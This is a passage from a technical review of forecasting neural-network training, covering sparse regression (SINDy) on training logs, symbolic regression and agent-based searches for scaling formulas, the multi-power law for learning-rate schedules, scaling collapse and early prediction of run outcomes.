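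Their predictions are also the only ones that use no future data, since they compute the forecast from past weights and then compare it with what happened. But forecasting where some weights will be in 5,000 steps is very different from forecasting the final loss. Hu and colleagues and van der Wal and colleagues related their states to outcomes that matter in practice, but they used measurements from all or most of the run. Redman and colleagues tested their method on one known equivalence and did not predict any outcomes.

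A fair test of the states or eigenvalues as forecasts would fit every step on one set of runs, including the standardisation and the final regression. The fitted model would then be applied to the first 10% or 20% of new runs with different seeds and settings. Its forecasts would have to be better than those made from the loss curve and hyperparameters over the same period. Only two of the 50 Pythia runs failed, so assessing early warning well would require many more failures.

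## Finding equations of motion by sparse regression

Dynamic mode decomposition fits a linear rule in which every variable usually gets some weight. Many of the equations that theorists have derived for training are nonlinear and have only a few terms each. Sparse regression searches for equations like these by fitting the recorded data with as few terms as possible from a long list of candidates. On the small quadratic model, it can recover the exact equations of motion. It can also return wrong equations that forecast almost perfectly until something disturbs the run.

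### The SINDy algorithm

The standard method is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy). Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced it for physical systems in *Discovering governing equations from data*, but it could also be applied to training logs.

1. Record the summary variables at closely spaced times, in one run or several.
2. Estimate how fast each variable is changing at each time, for example by subtracting the previous reading from the next one and dividing by the time between them.
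3. Build a library, which is a table with one row per recorded time and one column per candidate term. For the loss L and the squared gradient norm G, a library of all terms up to degree 2 has six columns: 1, L, G, L², LG and G².
4. For each variable, use least squares to write its rate of change as a weighted sum of the columns.
5. Set every coefficient smaller than a threshold λ to zero and refit using only the remaining columns. Repeat until no more coefficients disappear.
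6. Do all this for several values of λ and choose between them on data left out of the fit.

To choose how many terms to keep, Brunton and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against the number of terms and looking for the elbow, where adding terms stops improving accuracy much. With training logs, it is best to hold out entire runs for testing, because neighbouring readings from one run are nearly identical and holding out scattered readings makes the test too easy.

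Twelve logged variables give a library of 91 polynomial terms up to degree 2 and 455 up to degree 3. De Silva, Champion and colleagues (2020), who describe the standard software package in *PySINDy*, advise starting with a small library because each added term makes the regression less stable. They demonstrate the package on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with seven terms. From noiseless data, it found all seven terms and estimated their coefficients to within about 0.1%. With cruder derivatives and a different library and solver, it still found the right terms but estimated one coefficient as −1.21 instead of −1.

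The lasso, an older method for finding sparse equations, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty pushes small coefficients to zero but also shrinks the large ones. If the columns are uncorrelated and have equal length, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, so a penalty that turns 0.1 into 0 also turns 2.02 into 1.92. SINDy's final refit has no penalty, so it leaves 2.02 unchanged. Brunton and colleagues say that the lasso works well on this type of data but can be slow on very large datasets. According to *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025), it also tends to leave very small nonzero coefficients.

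### Recovering the two-direction equations

Under gradient flow, the quadratic model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 follows the two equations derived earlier:

dL/dt = −G
dG/dt = −2.02G + 0.04L

Suppose a run starts with weight errors of a = 1 and b = 10, and someone records L and G without noise every 0.1 units of time until t = 5. With the six-column library and a threshold of 0.01, SINDy returns

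dL/dt = −1.007G
dG/dt = −2.033G + 0.040L

The regression selected the right three terms out of twelve. The small errors in the coefficients come from estimating the derivatives from differences between readings, which overstates the slope of a steep exponential. If the readings are 0.5 apart, the coefficient of −2.02 becomes −2.37.

The forecast depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 deletes the coefficient 0.04, which looks negligible next to 2.02. The refitted equation is then roughly dG/dt = −1.97G, and the predicted loss levels off at 0.48 because the gradient decays too early. This forecast is off by only 0.03 at t = 5, but by 0.42 at t = 100, when the true loss has fallen to 0.07. The term that SINDy discarded describes the slow direction, which barely reduces the loss during the recording but accounts for nearly all later progress.

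Whether a term passes the threshold also depends on the units. If L is measured in units ten times larger, its coefficient in the second equation becomes 0.4 and the term is kept. Scaling all columns to the same length removes the dependence on units, but the term is still dropped because its contribution in the recorded stretch is about 20 times smaller than that of G. *Weak-form modified sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics* (2024) notes that SINDy works when noise is small and the scales of the dynamics do not differ by orders of magnitude. The two decay rates here differ by a factor of 100. One practical answer is to choose λ by the error of long forecasts on held-out runs, since omitting the term would hardly change the error in fitting the estimated derivatives.

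### When the fast direction has decayed

Now suppose the recording starts at t = 5, when a has almost vanished and G is practically 0.02L. The columns for L and G are then collinear, meaning that one is a fixed multiple of the other. Any equation of the form

dG/dt = pG + qL, with 0.02p + q = −0.0004

fits the data. The true pair, p = −2.02 and q = 0.04, satisfies this condition. So do p = −0.02 and q = 0, and so do p = 3 and q = −0.0604, where even the signs are wrong. The loss equation has the same problem, because −G and −0.02L are practically the same number.

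The remaining traces of a could in principle still determine p, but they are tiny. If the record is long and all readings are equally accurate, starting at t = 5 instead of t = 0 makes the estimate of p roughly 20,000 times less certain. Extending the record doesn't help, because later readings contain even less of a.

The preference for short equations makes this worse. SINDy may well return

dL/dt = −0.02L
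dG/dt = −0.02G

which has two terms instead of three and forecasts the rest of the run almost perfectly. Held-out runs recorded over the same late stretch would confirm it.

The perturbation considered earlier, which moves a from 0 to 3 at b = 10, raises L to 5 and G to 9.01. One unit of time later, the true loss is 1.10, but the fitted equation predicts 4.90. If SINDy had instead chosen dL/dt = −G for the loss and kept dG/dt = −0.02G, the predicted loss would have been −3.9, which is impossible because this loss is never negative.

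Brunton and colleagues draw a related distinction between Kepler's ellipses, which describe where the planets go, and Newton's laws, which also describe how an orbit changes after a push. A regression on the late part of a training run gives a description like Kepler's ellipses. It can be used to extrapolate an undisturbed loss curve, but not to predict how a run recovers from corrupted data or a change of learning rate.

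### Why real logs have the same problem

In real logs, the loss, gradient norm and weight norm often move together for long periods, and smooth trends correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. If a loss falls in a straight line while a weight norm grows as the square root of time, their correlation is −0.98. A regression can then replace one with the other and fit almost as well, so slightly different data can produce quite different equations. De Silva and colleagues warn that correlated columns cause this instability and recommend regularisation, which penalises large coefficients. Regularisation makes the equations more stable, but it can't identify which variable matters, because the data lack that information.

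Separate timescales are one source of collinearity, and they occur in networks as well as in the quadratic model. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) derives a two-variable equation for very wide networks trained by online SGD, where one variable changes much faster than the other. In such systems, the fast variable typically settles at a value that depends on the slow one, after which recording both variables gives little more information than recording one.

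Larger libraries add more near-duplicate terms. In the run from (1, 10), b hardly changes while a decays, so a² and a²b²/100 differ by less than 0.004 throughout. With measurement errors of that size, SINDy can't distinguish a linear term from a product of two variables.

Conserved quantities can make columns exactly collinear. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) starts from a model with two weights, a and w, whose output u = aw should equal 2. With K = a² + w², gradient flow gives

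du/dt = 2K − uK
dK/dt = 8u − 4u²

so u and K form a closed set, and a library of degree 2 contains every term needed. But a² − w² never changes during a run, and therefore K² = 4u² + c, where the constant c depends on the initial weights. In any single run one can replace −4u² by c − K² without changing the fit at all. Even perfect measurements can't resolve this, whereas two runs with different values of c can.

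### Fitting drift and noise separately

All of this assumes a deterministic rule, but SGD takes random steps. *Sparse learning of stochastic dynamic equations* (Boninsegna, Nüske and Clementi, 2017) extends SINDy to random dynamics, with molecules as the intended application. It uses separate regressions on the library to fit the drift, which is the average rate of change in a given state, and the diffusion, which is the strength of the random part. The target for the drift is the change between two readings divided by the time between them. The target for the diffusion is the squared change divided by that time, up to a constant. To find how the noise in two variables is related, one replaces the squared change with the product of their changes.

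This suits SGD, where the noise depends on the batch size and the current weights. For one weight error x with curvature 1 and gradient noise of variance 1, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes x by −0.1x on average, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Once x fluctuates around the minimum, estimating the noise variance to within 10% takes about 200 steps, while estimating the drift coefficient equally well takes about 1,900. At a learning rate of 0.01, the noise variance still takes about 200 steps, but the drift coefficient takes about 20,000 because each step moves the weight a much smaller fraction of the way back to the minimum.

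Boninsegna and colleagues found that SINDy's usual thresholding is not robust in the presence of such noise. They instead remove one term at a time, for instance the one with the smallest coefficient, refit after each removal, and use cross-validation to decide when to stop. (Cross-validation repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.)

They also prove that the method finds the best approximation the library allows, given unlimited data and ever shorter intervals between readings. The proof requires data from a system in equilibrium, meaning one that visits each state with a fixed long-run frequency. A network whose loss is still falling is not in equilibrium. The condition might hold roughly at the end of a run with a constant learning rate, but that is the least interesting part to forecast.

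A second condition applies when the variables summarise a larger state. Boninsegna and colleagues say that an equation without memory is meaningful if the chosen variables capture the slowest processes and there is a clear gap in timescale between these and the rest. Power-law curvatures, like those behind the power-law loss curves described earlier, produce a continuous range of rates with no obvious gap.

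Noise has one advantage because it keeps disturbing the steep directions. In the quadratic model, small-batch noise along a would prevent G from settling at exactly 0.02L, which would preserve some of the information that full-batch training loses. But it would also change the equation for the loss, because noise in steep directions raises the loss on average. If the library had no term for this effect, the regression would fit it with other terms and get their coefficients wrong.

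### Recording data that identify the equations

More varied data is the most direct remedy for collinearity. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the true equation belongs to a class in which different equations have different sets of solutions, and we have sampled all of the true equation's solutions. Any model whose solutions stay close to all the samples then has nearly the right equation, with an error that depends on the measurement and fitting errors. This guarantee does not cover data from a single run, which is only one solution.

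Runs with different hyperparameters help in the same way. In the earlier regression model with 100 equal curvatures and one example per step, the expected loss L changes by a fraction −2η + 102η² per step, where η is the learning rate. Runs at a single learning rate are enough to estimate this total but not the two terms separately. The loss falls at η = 0.01 but grows at η = 0.02, where a model that assumed progress proportional to η would predict learning twice as fast. With runs at both rates, regression on a library containing ηL and η²L recovers the coefficients −2 and 102, which imply that training diverges above η = 2/102, or about 0.0196. Brunton and colleagues extended SINDy to include such external parameters in the library.

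Deliberate perturbations can be informative without raising the loss much. At a = 0 and b = 10, moving a by 0.1 raises the loss by 1% but doubles G, from 0.01 to 0.02. The recovery from this push contains the information that the undisturbed run lacks. The push must have a component along a steep direction, and in a large network a random change to the weights may largely miss such directions. Power iteration, the method for measuring sharpness, also finds the steepest direction. A brief increase in the learning rate might also work and is easier to carry out.

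Stability selection, a general statistical technique, helps detect ambiguity by repeating the sparse fit on many random subsets of the data, preferably made up of whole runs, and counting how often each term appears. If two columns on the same scale explain the data equally well, each tends to appear in about half of the fits, which signals the ambiguity. But the counts can mislead. On the late part of the quadratic run, the lasso with unscaled columns would choose −0.02L over −G nearly every time, because it penalizes a coefficient of size 0.02 less than one of size 1.

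A Bayesian version by Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz (2021), in *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery*, gives each term a probability of belonging to the equation. Its "spike and slab" prior assumes that a coefficient is either zero or drawn from a broad distribution. In a test regression with three real terms among ten candidates, this prior concentrated the seven irrelevant coefficients sharply at zero. The Bayesian counterpart of the lasso left many of the coefficient distributions peaked away from zero, which made it hard to tell relevant and irrelevant candidates apart.

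Measurement noise calls for a different remedy. If each loss reading has an error of 0.01 and readings are 0.1 apart, the estimated slope has an error of about 0.07. The true slope late in the quadratic run is below 0.01, so the estimate is almost all noise. One can avoid differentiating by integrating the equation instead:

L(t₂) − L(t₁) = −∫ G dt

From t = 5 to t = 55 the loss falls by 0.29, and the error of the difference is only 0.014. Hirsh and colleagues fit the integrated trajectory this way. The related weak form multiplies the equation by a smooth function that is zero at both ends of an interval, then integrates by parts to move the derivative onto that function. *Data-driven Discovery of Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (2025) treats both as ways to avoid the sensitivity of numerical derivatives to noise and sparse sampling. SINDy also has a discrete-time form, which predicts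 the next reading directly and needs no derivatives.

None of these forms removes collinearity, because if G is 0.02L, then its integral is 0.02 times the integral of L. They also don't fully correct errors in the library columns. If G contains random errors with the same variance as its true values, the estimate from a regression on G alone will be only about half the true coefficient. Small batches also bias gradient norms upward, which adds an offset. A constant column can absorb this offset only if the gradient noise stays the same throughout training.

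### Has anyone tried this on neural networks?

Very few published papers seem to apply SINDy to neural network training, and the one clear example does not use summary variables. *Learning Gradient Flow* (Norman, Maute and colleagues, 2026) replaces some gradient computations with predictions to speed up optimisation. Only one of its five test problems involves a neural network. The network has 825 weights and two hidden layers of 25 units each, and it learns how an elastic block deforms under a twisting force. Its loss is the block's potential energy.

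Their method alternates between real and predicted steps. For 35 steps, Adam trains the network while the software records the weights and gradients. A regression then fits each component of the gradient as a linear function of the weights, and Adam takes the next 15 steps using the predicted gradients. The software then discards the fitted equations and starts recording again. It computes Adam's running averages from their known formulas, so the regression doesn't have to learn them. This is sensible, and anyone fitting summary variables could likewise supply the learning-rate schedule instead of inferring it by regression.

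After 2,000 steps the energy was −7.60, compared with −7.79 for ordinary Adam. When the energy was computed from random samples of 5,000 points instead of the full grid of 125,000, it was −7.39 after 3,000 steps, compared with −7.62 for Adam. With 35 predicted steps after every 35 real ones, the predictions consistently raised the energy, and the Adam steps had to lower it again.

Norman and colleagues show that recent gradients can predict the next few well enough to be usable, but this is not the same as finding equations of motion. Each equation has 826 coefficients fitted to only 35 recorded steps, so in general infinitely many equations fit those steps exactly. Ordinary least squares gave similar results, so sparsity contributed little. It would be fairer to compare their method with Adam after 1,400 steps, which uses the same number of gradient computations, than with the full Adam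 run. They also did not test a fitted equation on a separate training run.

No one seems to have published a test of this type for summary variables such as the loss, gradient norm and weight norm. SINDy's successes in physics and biology don't show whether short equations in the variables people log can describe training.

Before anyone relies on SINDy to find unknown equations, it would be good to test whether it can recover equations that theorists have already derived. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* derives a closed set of equations in 15 variables for a network with 240 hidden ReLU units and 720 weights. These equations reproduce the full network's loss almost to numerical precision, even though the network is learning features and a linear approximation around its initial weights becomes increasingly inaccurate. A library of all terms up to degree 2 in 15 variables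 has 136 columns, many of which would probably be nearly collinear in any single run, so the test would use recordings from many runs with different initial weights.

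## Finding formulas for loss curves by symbolic regression

Sparse regression can only choose terms from a preset library. If a loss falls as t^(−0.37), a library of polynomials doesn't contain the right term, and nobody knows the exponent in advance to add it. Symbolic regression builds its own terms by searching over mathematical expressions for a short one that fits the data, adjusting the constants along the way. Researchers have used it on training results since at least 2022, but the loss-curve formula with the strongest evidence so far was worked out by hand from planned experiments.

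### How the search works

The software stores each formula as a tree. For a + b·t^c, the top node is the plus sign. One of its branches ends in a, and the other leads to a multiplication sign that joins b to the power t^c. This formula has a complexity of 7, counting every operator, variable and constant.

PySR is a popular open-source program for this kind of search. Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*, describe how it works:

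1. Create several populations of random expressions.
2. Mutate some of them at random, for instance by changing a constant, swapping one operator for another, inserting a node or deleting a branch.
3. Cross pairs of expressions by exchanging branches. Crossing 2 + 3/t with 5·exp(−t) can give 2 + exp(−t) and 5·(3/t).
4. Simplify the results and fit their constants by numerical optimisation.
5. Copy the best expressions into other populations, and repeat from step 2.

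The software must fit each formula's constants before it can compare formulas fairly, because a formula with the right shape but the wrong constants fits the data badly. When Grayeli and colleagues applied symbolic regression to language model results, fitting and evaluating candidate formulas took more time than generating them.

A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so the program keeps the most accurate expression it has found at each level of complexity. Plotting error against complexity gives a trade-off curve, and the user looks for the point beyond which longer formulas barely reduce the error, much as when choosing the number of terms in SINDy.

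A formula can fit the data with a tiny error and still be wrong. On simulated data for Coulomb's law, which gives the electric force between two charges, PySR returned an expression of complexity 26 with an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹². It contained a sine and two exponentials, none of which belong in the law. Their contribution was too small to rule out using the data.

### Formulas that agree until the data run out

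The same problem is more serious for training results, because people usually want to extrapolate from them. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how many real images would match the benefit of data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped, cropped or recoloured copies. They trained an image classifier without augmentation on 13 subsets of a dataset, from 1,000 to 192,000 images, and assumed that accuracy follows a power law, a·x^(−c) + b, where x is the number of images.

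To check this assumption, they ran PySR on the same results for 24,000 iterations with a maximum complexity of 10. It returned a formula close to the assumed power law at complexity 5, and a different function that fitted better at complexity 10. When they allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, it returned a hyperbola. The table gives the accuracy each formula implies, using the constants from the search.

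| Training images | x^0.0613 − 1.269 | 0.898·exp(−1.35/(1 + 0.000168x)^0.761) | 0.867 − 10,799/(x + 17,236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 27% | 27% |
| 12,000 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 48,000 | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 192,000 | 84% | 82% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 106% | 87% | 86% |

Within the measured range, the power law stays within 4 percentage points of the other two formulas, but at a million images it gives an impossible accuracy. The exponential formula and the hyperbola differ by less than half a point throughout the range, yet the exponential levels off at about 90% accuracy and the hyperbola at about 87%. Reaching 86% would take about 550,000 images according to the exponential formula and 1.6 million according to the hyperbola. Calculating an exchange rate between augmentation and real data requires this same conversion from accuracy to number of images.

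Geiping and colleagues then refitted the constants of each form to the results with augmentation. The exponential form changed the estimated value of one augmentation but not the overall trends, and the hyperbola fitted the results with flips and crops less well than the original power law. So the main conclusions didn't depend much on the formula, at least within the measured range. The alternative formulas were found using only the runs without augmentation, so a better fit to those runs is weak evidence for them.

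### A language model as a guide

Random mutation wastes a lot of computation on expressions that no scientist would consider. Grayeli and colleagues' method, LaSR, adds a language model to PySR. After each round, the language model describes what the better formulas have in common, such as "power functions" or "symmetry". It then uses these descriptions to suggest new formulas in place of a small share of the random mutations and crossings.

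On 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, LaSR recovered 72 exactly with the language model making 1% of the changes. PySR recovered 59, or 62 when it could run for up to ten hours per equation. A language model has probably seen these equations in textbooks, so Grayeli and colleagues also tested 41 unfamiliar equations they had made up. They selected these because PySR did badly on them, which favours LaSR in the comparison. LaSR's formulas explained 91% of the variance in new data and PySR's explained 7%, but neither method recovered any of the true equations.

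They then searched for a scaling formula in results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests. The data were about 54,000 multiple-choice scores from 55 models, and the search took seven hours. It produced

score = E + A/(steps/B)^shots

where steps is the number of training steps and shots is the number of worked examples in the prompt. The fitted constants were E = 0.360, A = −0.025 and B = 116,000. The natural comparison is the Chinchilla formula, a widely used hand-written scaling law. In its usual form, for a model with N parameters after T training steps, it gives

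loss = L₀ + A·T^(−α) + B·N^(−β)

Grayeli and colleagues fitted a version of it to the scores. They also tried a hybrid in which the number of shots multiplies the exponent for training data.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Mean squared error on held-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Found by LaSR | 3 | 0.03598 ± 0.00265 |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.03610 ± 0.00268 |
| Chinchilla with shots | 5 | 0.03598 ± 0.00264 |
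| A single constant | 1 | 0.09324 ± 0.01992 |

The three scaling formulas are indistinguishable in accuracy, with a typical error of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. LaSR's formula needs fewer constants, but it is hard to believe. With zero shots its exponent is 0, so it predicts that every model scores 0.335 regardless of training. It also omits the number of parameters.

For any model trained for more than 116,000 steps, the formula's output lies between 0.335 and 0.360 whatever the number of shots. It is odd that something so nearly constant should beat a constant by such a margin. Either the gain comes from models with fewer training steps, or the constant was badly fitted. Grayeli and colleagues themselves warn that the trend can reverse for even numbers of shots, because most of their data had odd numbers. (This would require a negative B, so the constants above escape it.)

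The longer formulas on LaSR's trade-off curve include the cosine of the number of training steps. This term has no plausible meaning, but it is convenient for fitting the data because it oscillates so fast that it can take almost any value at the few step counts included.

### Agents that search for scaling formulas

In more recent work, a language model agent that can write and run code chooses the formula, decides which constants different groups of models should share, and writes the fitting procedure. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SLDBench v2*, report that an agent called SLDAgent produced formulas that extrapolated better than established human ones on the eight tasks of an earlier benchmark.

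Their own benchmark is harder. They collected 127 prediction problems from published experiments, fitted a standard sum of power laws to each suitable one, and kept the 30 on which it did poorly. The agent's formula must predict quantities such as a language model's loss or its score on a downstream test, in some tasks from hyperparameters like the learning rate and batch size. The agent fits the formula to smaller experiments and is scored on larger ones. In the median task, a typical test experiment uses 7.4 times as much compute as a typical fitting experiment.

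The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average of the test results, and negative for anything worse. Eight agent systems attempted each task three times. When they received all the smaller experiments, their median scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the standard power law. An R² of 0.75 means the typical error is half the standard deviation of the test results. That is accurate enough to rank some options, but only 19% of the runs scored above 0.9, and 11% scored 0 or below or produced no valid prediction.

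The agents outperform the power law partly because Meng and colleagues, as they acknowledge, chose tasks on which it fails. The power law is also a generic formula, and an expert on any one of these problems would probably use something better suited to it. Since the experiments are public, an agent may also recall a published formula instead of discovering one, even without internet access.

Meng and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents see only a price list and must buy the results they want. Prices were usually based on the computation each experiment took. Median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of runs that failed or scored 0 or below rose to 32%. Runs that bought everything did about as well as runs given everything for free, so the lower scores came from the choice of data.

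In one typical failure of extrapolation, an agent had to predict the error of image models from the number of training samples. To learn the shape of the curve, it obtained eight results in each of four groups of models that used little of its budget. It obtained only two results, both at small sample sizes, in each of 14 other groups. It then assumed that the same exponent, 0.05, applied to all of them. Two points at small sample sizes barely constrain the exponent, and those 14 groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. The agent's R² was −10.8. Some of its predictions were for 1,000 times the largest sample size it had obtained.

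A simpler experiment supports this reading. Meng and colleagues used fixed rules to select results at 2% of the total cost, then fitted the standard power law to them. Selecting the lowest-cost results from every group gave a median R² of −1.46, while covering as much of the cost range within groups as the budget allowed gave about 0. The best agent system on this version, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.57 at a median cost of 4%, so much better fits are possible with little data. But the agents' results are unstable. Over three attempts, between 20% and 47% of tasks had both positive and negative scores, depending on the system.

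### The multi-power law

The Chinchilla formula describes final losses for one family of learning-rate schedules. It doesn't describe what happens if one keeps the same number of steps but lowers the learning rate earlier, later or more abruptly. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, built a formula that takes the entire schedule as its input and returns the loss at every step:

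L(t) = L₀ + A·(S(t) + S_W)^(−α) − D(t)

The constant L₀ is the level the loss would approach in a very long run at a constant learning rate. S(t) is the sum of the learning rates used so far, and S_W is the part of that sum from the warm-up phase, when the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. Summing learning rates makes sense because, for small steps, a hundred steps at 0.01 move the weights about as far along the gradient-flow path as ten steps at 0.1. The power-law term in the middle of the formula therefore depends on how far training has moved along that path.

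The last term, D(t), is the additional fall in the loss from lowering the learning rate:

D(t) = B·Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k)·[1 − (1 + C·η_k^(−γ)·S_k(t))^(−β)]

The sum runs over all steps k up to t, and η_k is the learning rate at step k. Each reduction in the learning rate contributes in proportion to its size, η_(k−1) − η_k. The factor in square brackets delays the benefit. It is close to 0 just after the reduction and approaches 1 as S_k(t), the sum of learning rates since then, grows. C and β set how quickly the factor approaches 1, and γ allows that speed to depend on the new learning rate. The formula has seven constants: L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ.

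The quadratic model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 shows why the benefit of lowering the learning rate takes time to appear. Gradient noise of variance σ² in each direction keeps the weights from settling at the minimum and raises the loss by about ησ²/4 per direction, where η is the learning rate. If σ² is 1, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 eventually reduces this excess from 0.025 to 0.0025 in each direction. But along a direction with curvature h, the gap between the excess and its new level shrinks as e^(−2hS), where S is the sum of learning rates since the change. About two thirds of the improvement therefore takes 50 steps in the steep direction and 5,000 in the flat one. With a broad spread of curvatures, these exponentials add up to something like a power law, as they do for the loss itself.

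Luo and colleagues prove a version of this for quadratic losses with certain power-law distributions of curvature and noise, but their theory does not explain γ. They suspect that changing the learning rate in real networks also changes the curvature, which a quadratic model cannot reproduce.

They arrived at the formula by changing one thing at a time. In their simplest experiments, they held the learning rate constant for thousands of steps and then dropped it once, for example from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ at step 8,000. The next 3,000 steps at the lower rate add as much to the sum of learning rates as 900 steps at the higher one, so they compared the loss at step 11,000 with the loss at step 8,900 of a run that had kept the higher rate. The difference grew towards about 0.09. A power law fitted this growth better than an exponential curve, which levelled off too early. They repeated this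 with other learning rates to find how the constants depend on them, and used schedules with several drops to confirm that the contributions of the drops roughly add.

PySR would have been very unlikely to find this formula from a table of steps and losses. The sum over past reductions can't be computed from the numbers in a single row. Also, the step number, the learning rate and its sum all change together in a single run with a smooth schedule, whereas the two-stage experiments separated them.

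For each model size, Luo and colleagues fitted the constants on three complete loss curves. Two came from 24,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. The third came from a 16,000-step run with a single drop in the learning rate. They then predicted the loss curves for schedules not used in the fit, including runs three times as long, drops of different sizes, and schedules that hold the learning rate constant for most of the run before lowering it quickly.

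The formula's average absolute error was 0.0039 for a language model with 25 million parameters, 0.0038 for one with 100 million and 0.0053 for one with 400 million. Changing only the random seed changes the loss by about 0.001, so there is still a small error left to explain. The formula also did well on schedules that raise the learning rate again, although its derivation assumes that the learning rate only falls. To predict the final loss of a 128,000-step run, it needed about a fifth of the computation used to fit the Chinchilla formula and had less than a third of the error.

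Luo and colleagues tested the formula more strongly by using it to design a schedule. They chose the learning rate at every step to minimise the predicted final loss. The resulting schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and then drops it nearly to zero. In real training, it gave a final loss more than 0.02 below that of the cosine schedule, a difference several times the formula's average error. It also beat older schedules that hold the learning rate constant and then decay it, even after the team had tuned the length of the decay in those schedules.

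This test can distinguish between formulas that fit almost equally well. The momentum law, another hand-built formula, had average errors of 0.0047 to 0.0071 on the same unseen schedules, but Luo and colleagues prove that minimising its predicted loss leads to a collapsed schedule that is far from optimal. Minimisation favours schedules with a low predicted loss, even where the formula is wrong.

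Luo and colleagues made limited use of symbolic regression, to describe the final phase of their optimised schedule. In this phase the learning rate falls roughly as (1 − τ)^1.5 while τ goes from 0 to 1, so it is at about 35% of its peak halfway through. A schedule with exactly this shape outperformed the older hold-then-decay schedule but not the optimised one. This seems a sensible use of symbolic regression, since the curve was smooth and already known, and they tested the simplified version by training with it.

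The formula's constants depend on the batch size, and its accuracy declines at higher peak learning rates. It assumes fresh data at every step, so it doesn't cover overfitting to repeated examples. It has no term for model size, so each new size needs its own fit.

### Scaling collapse

In 2025 Qiu and colleagues reported that the loss curves of small and large models fall on a single curve after rescaling. They called this scaling collapse, and found that a departure from the curve indicates badly set hyperparameters.

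A simple calculation shows how such a collapse can arise. Suppose that the learning rate is constant and that the Chinchilla formula holds throughout the run, so the part of the loss above L₀ is A·t^(−α) + B·N^(−β). If the computation is proportional to the model size times the number of steps, the best way to spend a fixed amount makes the two terms keep the same ratio at the end of training for every N. Call the share from model size w, which works out as α/(α + β). Dividing the excess loss by its final value then gives

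w + (1 − w)·x^(−α)

where x is the fraction of training completed. The model size has dropped out, so all sizes share one curve.

With α = β = 0.5, the excess loss is 1.5 times its final value after a quarter of the run and 1.21 times after half. A curve from small runs can therefore be used to monitor a large one. Suppose L₀ is 1.8 and the loss is 2.85 after a quarter of the run. The excess is then 1.05, and the curve predicts a final loss of 1.8 + 1.05/1.5 = 2.50. If the loss is 2.70 at the halfway point, the forecast rises to about 2.55. The loss is falling more slowly than the curve from the smaller runs predicts, which is a reason to check whether the learning rate was scaled correctly.

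The comparison is sensitive to L₀, which nobody can measure directly. If the true value is 1.8 but one assumes 2.0, a run that ends at 2.50 has a rescaled loss of 1.29 at the halfway point instead of 1.21. That difference could be mistaken for the effect of a bad hyperparameter. The learning rate schedules must also have the same shape, since lowering the learning rate itself reduces the loss. A departure from the curve shows only that something differs from the small runs, not which setting is wrong. If all the runs share the same mistake, they may still fall on one curve.

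### What a formula should have to predict

Automated search hasn't yet produced a formula for training that clearly improves on good hand-written ones. PySR returned something close to the power law that Geiping and colleagues had already assumed, along with alternatives that fit the data about equally well. LaSR's formula matched the Chinchilla form on held-out scores but makes no sense when the number of shots is zero. The agents beat a generic power law, which is useful for someone who has no specialised formula, but that power law was chosen as a baseline that would fail.

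Searching for formulas may be more useful for deciding what to measure next. If two short formulas fit equally well but make different predictions at a million images, one run at 500,000 helps more in choosing between them than ten at 50,000. Meng and colleagues likewise suggest that agents should select experiments that distinguish between candidate formulas, rather than selecting by cost.

A formula should face the same test whether a person or a program proposed it. Researchers should fix the formula and its constants using small runs, then predict runs with a new schedule, a larger model and a different dataset. They should test each change separately and then all together, since a formula may handle a new schedule or a new size but not both. They should compare the prediction errors with the spread between random seeds and with the errors of a plain power law fitted to the same data.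 If some constants need refitting, the comparison should include the compute used for the extra runs.

The multi-power law convincingly passes the part of the test about schedules, but Luo and colleagues refitted it for each model size. They also fitted it to the entire published loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, so the close match shows that the formula is flexible enough to describe that run but doesn't show that it could have predicted it. Scaling collapse addresses model size when the other settings are scaled along with it. A combined formula could take its dependence on the schedule from the multi-power law and its dependence on size from scaling collapse. The most informative check would be to use this formula to choose the schedule for a model larger than any in the fit, then train that model.

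## Predicting a run's outcome from its first epochs

People who try hundreds of hyperparameter settings mainly want to know early which runs will end badly, so that they can stop them and use the computers for something else. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trace such forecasts back to learning-curve extrapolation. In 2015 Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter fitted a mixture of standard curve shapes to the first part of a run, extended it, and stopped the run if it was unlikely to beat the best result so far. Klein and colleagues later replaced the fixed shapes with a Bayesian neural network, which gives a probability for each possible continuation. In 2018 Baker and colleagues made predictions from the network's architecture and hyperparameters as well as its early curve. Many tuning programs make no forecast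 and simply stop runs that are doing worse than others at the same stage. This only works if there are other runs to compare with.

### Nearly 24,000 short runs

Naik and colleagues asked how much one can learn from a single run's first epochs, and whether measurements of gradients and weights add anything to the loss and accuracy curves. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (a network with only fully connected layers) on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The six combinations of network and dataset gave 23,788 runs, each with up to 15 epochs of SGD.

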